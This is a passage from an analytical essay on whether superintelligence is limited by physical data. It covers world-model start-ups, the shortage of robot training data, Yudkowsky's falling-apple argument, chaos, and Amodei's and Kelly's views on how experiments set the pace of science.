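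For everyday physics, video probably makes up for much of this problem because it shows so many interventions. V-JEPA 2 is an encouraging example. Its 62 hours of robot data, less than 0.01 percent of the amount of video it used, were enough to connect movements with their results for a few simple tasks. Video helps less with quantities a camera doesn't record, such as the weight of a box or the strength of a grip, and it cannot show the result of something nobody has tried.

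### AMI Labs and World Labs

Two start-ups have attracted most of the money for world models. One of them, LeCun's AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned at the time that it was starting with fundamental research and would not release a product within three months (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). In September, Michael Rabbat, who leads its work on world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026, summarizing a TechCrunch report). The best public evidence for its approach is still V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and Rabbat helped to develop at Meta.

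World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has announced a product that creates 3D scenes from text, pictures, video or rough layouts (*Marble*, 2025). In September 2026, it introduced a larger model that can generate up to a minute of video along a chosen camera path or reconstruct a real place from photographs (*Atlas*, 2026). It released the model more widely in November. The chip maker AMD completed its purchase of World Labs that month, for shares worth about $8 billion, according to Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026).

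Atlas is good evidence that a model can learn the shape and appearance of places from images. World Labs' published comparisons cover only camera control and 3D reconstruction, so they don't test whether Atlas can predict what happens when someone pushes a table in one of those places. Diario TI's *World Labs presenta Atlas, un modelo de IA* notes that the company ran these tests itself. In the camera test, Atlas received the exact camera path, while its competitors worked from a written description. By November 2026, neither company had publicly shown that its models understand everyday physics as well as a child does.

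### Do video models count as current methods?

Success with video would confirm LeCun's claim that the field has to change direction if "current methods" means language models trained on text, but would refute it if the term means large networks trained by prediction on recorded data, because that broader definition includes video models. V-JEPA 2 and Atlas are both transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and World Labs reports that Atlas improves with more training compute, as language models do.

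The broader definition is more sensible here, because developers can already attach a video model to a language model without giving up either. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, and the combined 8-billion-parameter system answered 84 percent of questions correctly on PerceptionTest, a benchmark about the content of videos. The frontier laboratories could add such a component and keep the rest of their approach.

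JEPA is harder to count as a current method than the generators are, because it predicts representations instead of the data itself, and V-JEPA 2 chooses its actions by searching through predicted outcomes. If only systems of this kind learned physics well, the shortage of physical detail in text would have pushed research toward a different method. But the change would be smaller than LeCun's criticism of language models suggests, because these systems still get most of their knowledge from prediction on recorded data.

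## Robots and the shortage of data from physical action

A video of someone picking up a cup doesn't record how hard the hand squeezes, or which motor commands would make a robot do the same. To learn from examples, a robot needs recordings that combine what its cameras saw with the position of its joints and the commands its motors received. AI developers could train on text and video that people had already made for each other and put on the internet. Hardly anyone had a reason to record motor commands, so no comparable archive exists.

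Building a dataset of robot actions is slow because each attempt at folding a real towel happens in real time, and making two attempts at once requires two robots. Recordings from one robot may also work poorly for another. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the start-up Physical Intelligence, describes how people fold laundry with a light two-armed robot by tilting its gripper to pin the cloth against the table. The UR5e, a larger industrial robot, does better by gripping the cloth from straight above.

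Robotics also faces Moravec's paradox, the observation that seeing and handling objects, which people find effortless, require far more computation from a machine than abstract reasoning. AI systems could therefore solve research-level mathematics problems before they could reliably load a dishwasher.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to measure the shortage. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text. He doesn't show the conversion, but text alone gives a similar figure. The 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 hold about 11 trillion words, and a typical adult reads about 240 words a minute:

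11 × 10^12 words / 240 words a minute = 4.6 × 10^10 minutes, or about 87,000 years

The largest dataset from remotely operated robots that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At that rate, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to wait that long, and data collection has already sped up. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data". Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling objects, growing by 10,000 hours a week. Generalist says the total had passed half a million hours by April 2026. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures.

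| Data | Hours | Years, counting day and night |
|---|---|---|
| A child's waking life to age four | 16,000 | 1.8 |
| Largest remote-operation dataset, mid-2025 (Goldberg) | about 9,000 | 1 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 |
| Text and images for a vision-language model (Goldberg) | about 880 million | 100,000 |

At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would still need about 1,700 years to close the gap. If its total doubled every year instead, the company would need 11 years. Its data also differ from the kind Goldberg counted. Generalist says it pre-trains its models on recordings from devices that people wear while they work, without any robot data.

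A better reply to Goldberg is that robots may not need 100,000 years of data. That figure measures how much less robot data there is than text, not how much data a capable robot needs. A four-year-old, who has been awake for less than two years in total, handles objects better than any robot, though children have innate abilities and a better way of learning. Robots can also start from models already trained on internet data. In one experiment on pouring water, a robot scored 0.90 out of 1 when its visual network had been pre-trained on ordinary images, and 0.03 when the same network started from scratch.

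### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

Most general-purpose robot models are vision-language-action models. They extend a vision-language model so that it produces movements as well as text. Ai and colleagues describe how π0.7, which has about 5 billion parameters, controls a robot:

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, a few earlier frames and the positions of the robot's joints.
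2. It also receives the task, such as "peel vegetables", and the next step, such as "pick up the peeler". A separate image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.
3. A vision-language model that Google trained on text and images processes all of this.
4. A smaller network, the action expert, starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into 50 consecutive motor commands.
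5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then the cycle repeats with new images. At 50 commands a second, that takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

Like a modern video generator, the action expert picks one possibility instead of averaging several. If a robot can reach around a bottle on the left or the right, the action expert picks one side. Averaging the two paths would send the arm into the bottle and knock it over.

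Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the recorded movements, given the images and the instruction. This is still prediction on recorded data, so it fits the broad definition of current methods.

Imitation normally requires good examples, so developers throw away failed attempts, which makes the shortage worse. Ai and colleagues kept them and labelled each recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is in use, they ask the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. They tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts by starting with the best 30 percent of the recordings and adding progressively worse ones. The model kept improving when the recordings were labelled, but the extra data could make it worse when they weren't.

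### Four ways to get more data

Remote operation gives the most exact data, because the robot records its own joint movements while a person controls it. However, each hour of data takes at least an hour of skilled work. Operators usually can't feel what the robot touches, and Generalist argues that this makes their movements slower and less fluid.

Differences between robots' bodies have limited the reuse of data less than they might have. π0.7 was trained without any laundry data from the UR5e robot, yet it folded shirts on that robot successfully 80 percent of the time. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with the UR5e, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. If this holds for other tasks, developers can collect data on cheap robots and use it for expensive ones.

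Video of people is far more plentiful than robot data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds 35,000 years of video. That is probably too low, since uploads at 500 hours a minute would exceed it in about 14 months. But he argues that software can't recover finger movements from two-dimensional images precisely enough to train a robot. Head-mounted cameras and wearable devices give a closer view, but a person's five fingers still move differently from a two-jaw gripper.

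Video may work better as preparation for training on robot data than as a replacement for it. Meta's V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of ordinary video and then needed only 62 hours of robot video. The Swiss start-up mimic robotics says in a press release that its model, built on a video generator, can learn some factory tasks from 30 minutes of robot data, compared with 30 hours or more for earlier methods.

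Simulation can supply millions of attempts without wearing out a robot, and it works well for flight. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* describes MonoRace, a drone from Delft University of Technology whose control network learned by trial and error in a simple physics simulator. On a real course in Abu Dhabi, it flew two laps in 16.56 seconds and beat the times of three former human world champions.

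Handling objects is much harder to simulate, because a small error in friction can change the outcome completely. Suppose a robot holds a glass of water that weighs 0.4 kilograms, or 3.9 newtons, between two fingers. Friction can support at most

2 × μ × F

where F is the force of each finger and μ measures how well the surfaces grip. If the simulator sets μ at 0.5, pressing with 4 newtons supports 4.0 newtons and the glass stays up. If condensation lowers the true value to 0.4, the same grip supports only 3.2 newtons and the glass falls. A drone that drifts slightly off course can correct itself a moment later, but a robot may not get a second chance with a glass.

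Pressing harder would help a robot hold a sturdy glass but could break a thin one. Soft objects are harder to handle. Cloth, for example, changes shape wherever the robot touches it, and each fold affects the next. Goldberg says that simulations of robots handling objects look realistic but are physically wrong, and that researchers regard accurate simulation as a grand challenge.

Data from robots in use avoids these errors because the robots work with real objects, and Goldberg prefers this source. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted more than 100 million packages. Agility Robotics claims in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* that its humanoid robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours.

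Working robots produce data with little variety, because a robot gets a job only if it can already do it, and most such jobs are repetitive. In a ten-hour contest that Figure AI held at its own site, its robots sorted 12,732 parcels and an intern sorted 12,924, according to Soha's *Sinh viên đánh bại robot sau 10 tiếng thi phân loại*. The robots' work provides a lot of data about sorting parcels but almost none about other tasks, such as peeling a carrot.

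Goldberg proposes expanding from one job to similar ones. His company used its experience with sorting packages to teach robots to stack them. He also wants to combine learning with conventional engineering, such as programs that calculate a safe path for an arm, to make robots reliable enough to sell sooner. He accepts that learned models will eventually overtake this approach, so his disagreement with Generalist is mainly about timing.

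Physical Intelligence is trying to gather experience from many companies at once. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), it announced a service that lets other robot makers train its models on their own data. Its partners include Weave Robotics, whose robots fold clothes at a San Francisco laundry, and Ultra, which packs warehouse orders, according to 中村 (2026) in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence still had no revenue and was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*.

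### What more data buys

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) reports the clearest public experiment on how robots improve with more data. The team recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and tested the trained robots more than 15,000 times. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad.

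The score depended mostly on how many different places and objects the training data covered. The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law:

1 − score = β × X^α

X is the number of places, each with its own object, and β and α are fitted constants, with α negative. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped improving performance. With 32 places, it levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place.

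This makes it easy to train a useful robot for one simple task. In an afternoon, four people collected enough data to train robots on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Across these and the two earlier tasks, the robots succeeded 85 to 92.5 percent of the time in eight unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects.

High reliability takes much more data. When trained on data from 32 places, the robot scored about 0.93 at placing the mouse. Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, 37 times as many. If the same trend held, 0.999 would take nearly 100,000. These predictions extend a line through only six points, and they assume that the robot learns each task separately.

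Generalist claims that broad pre-training reduces this burden. Its GEN-0 models followed a power law as the pre-training data grew, provided the models were large enough. A model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while models with 6 and 7 billion continued. The next model, GEN-1, reached 99 percent on three tasks with about one hour of robot data for each:

| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
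|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns give better evidence for the value of data than the last, because they compare versions of GEN-0 with and without pre-training. GEN-1 had more data, but it also used reinforcement learning and other new methods, so the last column doesn't show what the data contributed. Generalist says some other tasks fell short of 99 percent. It has since announced GEN-1.5, which it says can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. All of these are the company's own results.

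Physical Intelligence has focused more on unfamiliar homes. All the experiments in *π0.5* (2025) took place in locations absent from the training data, including three real homes. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, giving it sequences of three to six instructions, such as to tidy items or wipe up spills. They report that success rates often exceed 90 percent on familiar tasks but are 60 to 80 percent on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot.

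Variety mattered here too, since removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. Ai and colleagues admit that they can't be sure which tasks are really new because their dataset is so large. In August 2026, Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, called weak generalisation the biggest bottleneck for robots, according to 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026).

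### Tests by outsiders

Few outsiders have tested these models. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that real-robot benchmarks are expensive to run and that robotics has no equivalent of the public chatbot rankings. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, reports that most studies give a robot at most 25 attempts per condition, too few to reliably distinguish models of similar ability.

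PhAIL is a public benchmark that measures how quickly and reliably a real robot arm does commercial tasks. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model worked at 5 percent of human speed, according to Positronic Robotics' *How Do You Know If a Robot Is Getting Better?*. This is far below what the robot companies report for their own demonstrations. GEN-1 and π0.7 came out a month later, so the figure doesn't cover them.

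In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published a benchmark for language models that write code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100. All nine models steered the robot perfectly through a warehouse. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Grasping was the main difficulty, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. The results are weak evidence about models trained on robot data, and a simulator may misrepresent grasping.

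Better control software can make up for some of the weakness. Laurente-Ticong describes a test by Robocurve in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. After Robocurve let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in 10 of 10, with a median of 4 minutes and no new training data. Anthropic also found that a language model's score at controlling robots depends as much on the robot's body and controls as on the model.

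### Does superintelligence need a body?

The definition of superintelligence covers science and practical planning but doesn't require dexterity. Robots' difficulty with tasks like laundry therefore matters here only if a system without physical skill also reasons worse or can't carry out its plans.

The first possibility comes from embodied cognition, a school of thought in psychology and philosophy. Its supporters argue that people build even abstract ideas out of moving, touching and handling things. On this view, a system that has never lifted anything has only a second-hand idea of weight. Generalist, which sells models for robots and so has an interest in the conclusion, goes further and says that machines can make sense of the knowledge on Wikipedia only by experiencing the physical world. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is more sceptical of world models, a popular remedy.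 She told 文汇报 that people now propose them as the answer to whatever AI does badly, though it isn't clear what they should model.

Progress in mathematics counts against the strong version of the argument, which says that abstract thought in general requires a body. Systems without bodies now solve research-level problems, so even if human mathematics has a bodily basis, a machine can learn mathematics without one. A supporter could answer that these systems inherited their concepts from people with bodies, and that such concepts may not be enough when a problem needs a new idea about the physical world. This narrower claim is hard to test because every leading language model has learned from human writing.

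A system doesn't need a robot to learn from the consequences of actions. 文汇报 describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft by practising inside its own world model. The task takes thousands of actions, and nobody had taught the system how to play. However, Minecraft has much simpler physics than a kitchen.

A superintelligence without hands could still get things done by directing human technicians or automated laboratories, just as the head of a large laboratory can run a research programme without touching the equipment. Physical Intelligence's experiments give a small example. A person coached π0.7 through cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task missing from its robot data, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then trained a second model to give the instructions, and the robot did about as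 well as it had with the human coach. The second model planned the steps but did not have to produce any motor commands.

Some physical skills are hard to put into words, however. A mechanic can feel that a bolt is about to strip, but may struggle to explain this to whoever is giving the instructions. People also work at human speed, and a system that needed millions of them would have to hire and coordinate them. A shortage of capable robots would therefore slow a superintelligence's efforts to build and test things, even if it did not prevent one from existing.

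The shortage of robot data would be a direct obstacle if superintelligence had to include every job people do, because a system would then have to outperform the best surgeons and plumbers at physical work. If the term covers only cognitive work, the system must know what will happen when a plumber turns a valve, but it doesn't have to turn the valve itself. Even the higher standard that Genewein and colleagues set, outperforming tens of thousands of experts over ten years, doesn't clearly require a body. Those experts would have technicians and instruments, so a fair comparison would give the system the same support.

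## What can be worked out by reasoning and what needs an experiment

A superintelligence that directs human technicians still has to wait for their results. How much this would hold it back depends on what it could work out from observations it already has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, gives an extreme answer in *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a serious hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's older theory more likely.

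### Three frames of a falling apple

Three is the smallest number of frames that can show acceleration. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the apple's heights in consecutive frames and Δt is the time between frames, then

acceleration = (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / Δt²

At 30 frames a second, the part in brackets is about 1.1 centimetres. If each webcam pixel covers a millimetre of the scene, that is 11 pixels, and misjudging the middle height by one pixel changes the answer by 18 percent. Any three heights fit some constant acceleration exactly, so the reasoner would need a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant.

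Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes the acceleration that Newton's theory predicts by a fraction of about

gR/c² = (9.8 × 6.4 × 10^6) / (3 × 10^8)² = 7 × 10^−10

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the Earth's radius and c is the speed of light. An apple released in the first frame has fallen 2.2 centimetres by the third. The two theories therefore disagree about its position by 1.5 × 10^−11 metres, which is less than the width of an atom. A pixel is about 65 million times larger.

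Even a perfect camera would not help much. The reasoner doesn't know the strength of gravity in advance, so it has to estimate g from the same frames. A value of g larger by 7 parts in 10 billion would make Newton's theory fit as well as Einstein's.

When two theories fit equally well, a reasoner can rank them only by something other than the data, such as simplicity. Yudkowsky has in mind Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of about

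2^(−L)

where L is the length of its shortest program in bits. If general relativity took 100 more bits to write than Newton's theory, it would start out about 10^30 times less likely, and frames that fit both theories equally well would never change that ratio. A rule that everything accelerates downwards at a constant rate would be shorter than either. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of compute for small gains.

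The computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that the frames don't even favour Newton's idea that masses attract each other. Two apples dropped side by side fall at the same rate and don't visibly move together. If each weighs 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons, enough to move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction, the reasoner would have to assume an unseen object about 10^25 times as massive as anything in view, and it would be simpler to assume that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

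But the spaceship also supports Yudkowsky's case. Einstein started from the idea that a person in a small closed room can't tell gravity from a steady acceleration of the room, which eventually led him to general relativity. A reasoner with enough computing power might also reach that theory from the apple.

### Finding a hypothesis and confirming it

titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the reasoner would give the correct theory a high probability. On that reading the claim is wrong, because the frames contain almost nothing that favours general relativity. If Yudkowsky means only that the theory would be somewhere on a long list of candidates, he may be right, but the reasoner would still need other observations to pick it out.

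Einstein found general relativity by thinking about existing results, but physicists needed a new measurement to test its prediction about starlight. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds (a hundredth of a degree) per century. General relativity accounted for the difference in 1915. It also predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers checked during an eclipse in 1919.

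The rest of Yudkowsky's story follows the same pattern. Stars begin to flicker in a code that carries pictures, and a civilisation with an average IQ of 140 spends ten years studying the first one, which contains about 4.2 million bits. Two main theories survive, and the first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to favour one of them. The third picture forces a major change to the equations, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected. The civilisation learns an enormous amount from each picture, but it can't choose between its theories until it sees another one.

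*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, adds the objection that even if a few images contained enough information to reveal the law of gravity, working out the law from them might take far too many steps. The essay compares this to finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The map determines the answer, but trying every route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the age of the universe. Intelligent systems avoid some of this work by reusing what they have already learned, so the author thinks no system could be superintelligent while knowing nothing about the world.

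Finding the shortest route doesn't require trying every route, which weakens the example. In 2006, mathematicians proved they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points, using methods that rule out huge numbers of routes at once. Better methods can therefore save a lot of work, but someone has to discover them first.

One reader of the essay objected that AlphaZero quickly rediscovered centuries of chess theory from the rules alone. When someone made a similar point about Go, the author replied that the program became good by playing a huge number of games, which is itself a lot of processing. Another reader suggested that a superintelligence could act before settling on a theory, by keeping millions of hypotheses in mind and relying on what most of them predict, such as that unsupported objects fall. This seems right for everyday actions, but it fails when the hypotheses disagree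 about the result that matters.

A third reader took the apple claim to describe a theoretical ideal rather than a machine anyone could build. Yudkowsky's text supports this reading, because he says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence won't come close to using its sensory data efficiently.

Any real system would start with far more than three frames. A language model begins with most of published science, including general relativity. The harder question is whether it could invent a concept that no human has written down. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible "abstraction barrier", an idea they credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. On this view, models trained on human concepts may become very good at combining them without being able to form new ones from raw measurements. If so, current methods would be limited in finding hypotheses as well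 as in testing them. Genewein and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the barrier exists.

### Underdetermination

Philosophers call a theory underdetermined when the available evidence fits at least one rival equally well. Webcam footage of a falling apple leaves even the basic form of Newton's law of gravity underdetermined. Gravity might weaken with the square or the cube of the distance from the Earth's centre, and a webcam could not detect the difference over a fall of one metre.

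The Moon's orbit shows whether gravity follows an inverse-square or an inverse-cube law. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is. An inverse-square law therefore predicts that its acceleration towards the Earth will be 3,600 (60²) times smaller than the apple's, while an inverse-cube law predicts 216,000 (60³) times smaller. The Moon's orbit gives a figure close to 3,600. A clever reasoner could work out that the Moon would distinguish the two laws, but would still have to observe it to learn which one holds.

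In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives particle physics as a modern example. Physicists have developed many theories but can't choose between them because accelerators produce only limited data. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The data-processing inequality implies that further analysis of the existing data can't supply the missing information.

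Underdetermination depends on which observations are available, so it can disappear when somebody builds a new instrument. It also matters less when the rival theories agree about the task at hand, as Newton's and Einstein's do for an engineer designing a bridge.

### Chaos and the limits of forecasts

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially. If the first error is δ₀, the error after time t is roughly

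δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(t/T)

T is the error-growth time, in which the error becomes e, or about 2.7, times larger. A forecast stops being useful once the error reaches some limit Δ, which happens after

t = T × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Making the measurements a million times more precise extends the forecast by about 14 error-growth times (T × ln(10^6), where T is the error-growth time). Another millionfold improvement adds only 14 more. If a weather forecast had an error-growth time of two days, the first improvement would add about four weeks. The real gain would probably be smaller, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow faster than errors in large weather systems.

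This limit applies even to a forecaster that knows the laws of physics perfectly and has unlimited compute. Amodei therefore expects that a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers in cases such as the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under each other's gravity.

Chaos restricts control much less than it restricts prediction. A system that can keep measuring and correcting doesn't need a long forecast. A racing drone, for example, doesn't have to predict every gust before it takes off. Averages can also be predictable when details are not, and many practical plans need only averages. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

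### How far experiments set the pace

In *Thinkism* (Kelly, 2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticises the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. He responds to a scenario in which a new superintelligence works out how proteins fold within hours, orders custom proteins by mail and has working nanotechnology in a few days. Kelly argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a faster mind doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism.

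Amodei agrees that the physical world would hold back even his "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He lists five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves:

| Limiting factor | Example | What might ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Animal experiments can take months | Cell tests that replace experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists can't choose between theories | New instruments |
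| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems; the chemistry of human metabolism | Tools that isolate one effect, though not for long-range forecasts |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Better trials or simpler rules |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

He still expects very fast progress. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes his forecast that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

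A simple formula shows what this would take. If w is the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for the physical world, and AI makes the rest s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If waiting takes up half the time, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the overall speed. A tenfold speed-up requires waiting to take up less than a tenth of the time. In much of biology it probably takes up more than that, so Amodei's forecast depends on AI reducing the time spent waiting as well as the time spent thinking.

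Amodei's main evidence is that a few discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that scientists could have made many of them earlier. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool based on a bacterial defence against viruses. He says that biologists had known about this defence since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. That overstates how much they knew, because they had seen the repeated DNA sequences by the 1980s, but an experiment first showed in 2007 that these protect bacteria from viruses. Better thinking might have prompted biologists to do that experiment sooner, but they would still have needed to do it.

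Genewein and colleagues describe similar frictions. Building things takes time and energy, measurements have limited precision, and people can't simulate organisms, economies or the weather well enough to avoid waiting to see what they do. They use the term "embodied bottleneck" for the need to test new concepts against physical reality. An AI may propose biological mechanisms quickly, but the speed of chemical reactions and cellular processes limits how quickly anyone can confirm them.

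They also consider that research may get harder as a field matures. They cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. AI could meet that kind of demand quickly, since they expect effective compute to grow enough in little more than a year to run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost. But they add that more compute would meet only the demand for thinking, because artificial researchers still have to run experiments.

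Human scientists face the same waits, so slow experiments don't prevent a system from being far better at science than the best humans. They matter more under Genewein and colleagues' standard, which also requires a superintelligence to finish tasks perhaps ten times faster than its human rivals. If a ten-year medical project includes a two-year study of patients that nobody can shorten or replace, no system could finish the project in one year. No system, however intelligent, could meet a standard that required a tenfold speedup on every task.

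### Fewer experiments, and more at once

Yudkowsky accepts that data limits what any reasoner can learn. On average, one more bit of observation can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Most experiments rule out far less, so this limit leaves a lot of room for improvement.

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 molecules kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. If the molecule still works when mixed with the others, a researcher can test half of them together, then half of whichever group contains it, and so on, and find it in ten weeks.

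Running the tests in parallel is faster still. The researcher labels the molecules with ten-digit binary numbers from 0 to 1,023 and prepares ten mixtures. The first contains every molecule whose first digit is 1, the second every molecule whose second digit is 1, and so on. After one week, the ten results give the ten digits of the right molecule's number. A laboratory with enough equipment could also test all 1,024 molecules separately in that week.

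Real experiments rarely work this neatly. Results are noisy, molecules interfere with each other, and the right molecule may not be among the candidates. Some steps also have to happen in order; for example, nobody can test a drug's dose before finding the drug. Amodei thinks most major discoveries in biology don't depend on each other like this, so AI could pursue many at once. If so, parallel work would speed up the field as a whole much more than it would speed up any single treatment.

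Simulation could replace some experiments. Kelly objects that researchers must check a simulation against the thing it represents, and that this check can go no faster than the real process. Shortcuts in medicine need the same kind of check. A blood test might show within months whether a drug slows ageing, but researchers first have to establish that the test predicts how long people live. They could check this in old blood samples from people whose later health they already know. Once they had a reliable test or simulation, they could use it many times without repeating the long wait.

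### Proteins, enzymes and automated laboratories

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, shows how much AI can learn from existing measurements. DeepMind trained the 2020 version on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, an archive founded in 1971. Measuring a single structure could take months or years. AlphaFold also learned from databases of protein sequences and from its own more confident predictions. It has since predicted more than 200 million structures.

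That is over 1,000 predictions for every measured structure AlphaFold learned from. Kelly's claim that thinking about known results can't replace new experiments was therefore too strong, at least for protein shapes. But the laboratory work that produced those measured structures had taken about 50 years, and few other fields have an archive as large, consistent and open. AlphaFold is also less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, because it has less evidence about them.

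It can be hard to tell how much of a discovery came from the AI. Suppose an AI system helps identify a new enzyme, but a laboratory had already studied that enzyme for years and shared its findings with the system. This would be weak evidence that AI can make such discoveries without years of human laboratory work. The system might still have contributed an important idea, and even a system that only helps experts interpret their results could speed up science.

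Automated laboratories also let an AI system collect new data. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory to make proteins without living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients in six rounds, and the companies say that the best recipe cut the cost of making one test protein by 40 percent. Each round averaged about 6,000 mixtures, far more than a person could prepare by hand, but GPT-5 still had to wait for the results of one round before designing the next. The task suited automation because the reactions take hours and a machine can measure how much protein they produce, but a robotic laboratory can't shorten a study that has to follow patients for five years.

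## Whether AI research inside a data centre can lead to general superintelligence

Research on AI software is faster than research in biology because many of its experiments run on computers and finish within hours or days. If AI systems took over this work, each generation could help build a better one, and progress might become self-reinforcing even with little new hardware. This hypothetical process is called a software intelligence explosion. It would first produce a system that far exceeds people at AI research. People disagree about how quickly such a system could master law, medicine, management and the other fields that superintelligence requires.

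### Reed's case for deployment

Reed argues that no system could reach general superintelligence from inside a data centre. His first premise is that skill needs practice. At Mechanize, a start-up that makes practice tasks for reinforcement learning, one engineer spends about a week building a task that targets a single weakness in a frontier model. If practice at some tasks made models better at everything, Reed suggests, developers wouldn't have to fix weaknesses one at a time. But GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people, so practice on one task can help with others, at least when they are similar.

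Reed's second premise is that developers have no records of most work. He guesses that if the internet had never existed and developers had to commission every example of computer code, teaching a model to program would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most occupations are in that position today. The web has plenty of advice about raising money for a company, but no archive that shows people doing it step by step. To illustrate the difference between advice and practice, he says that Claude can write convincing advice about the board game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. However, Dominion has exact rules and a definite winner, so a model could practise against itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. The example shows that advice can't replace practice, but not that the practice has to happen outside the data centre.

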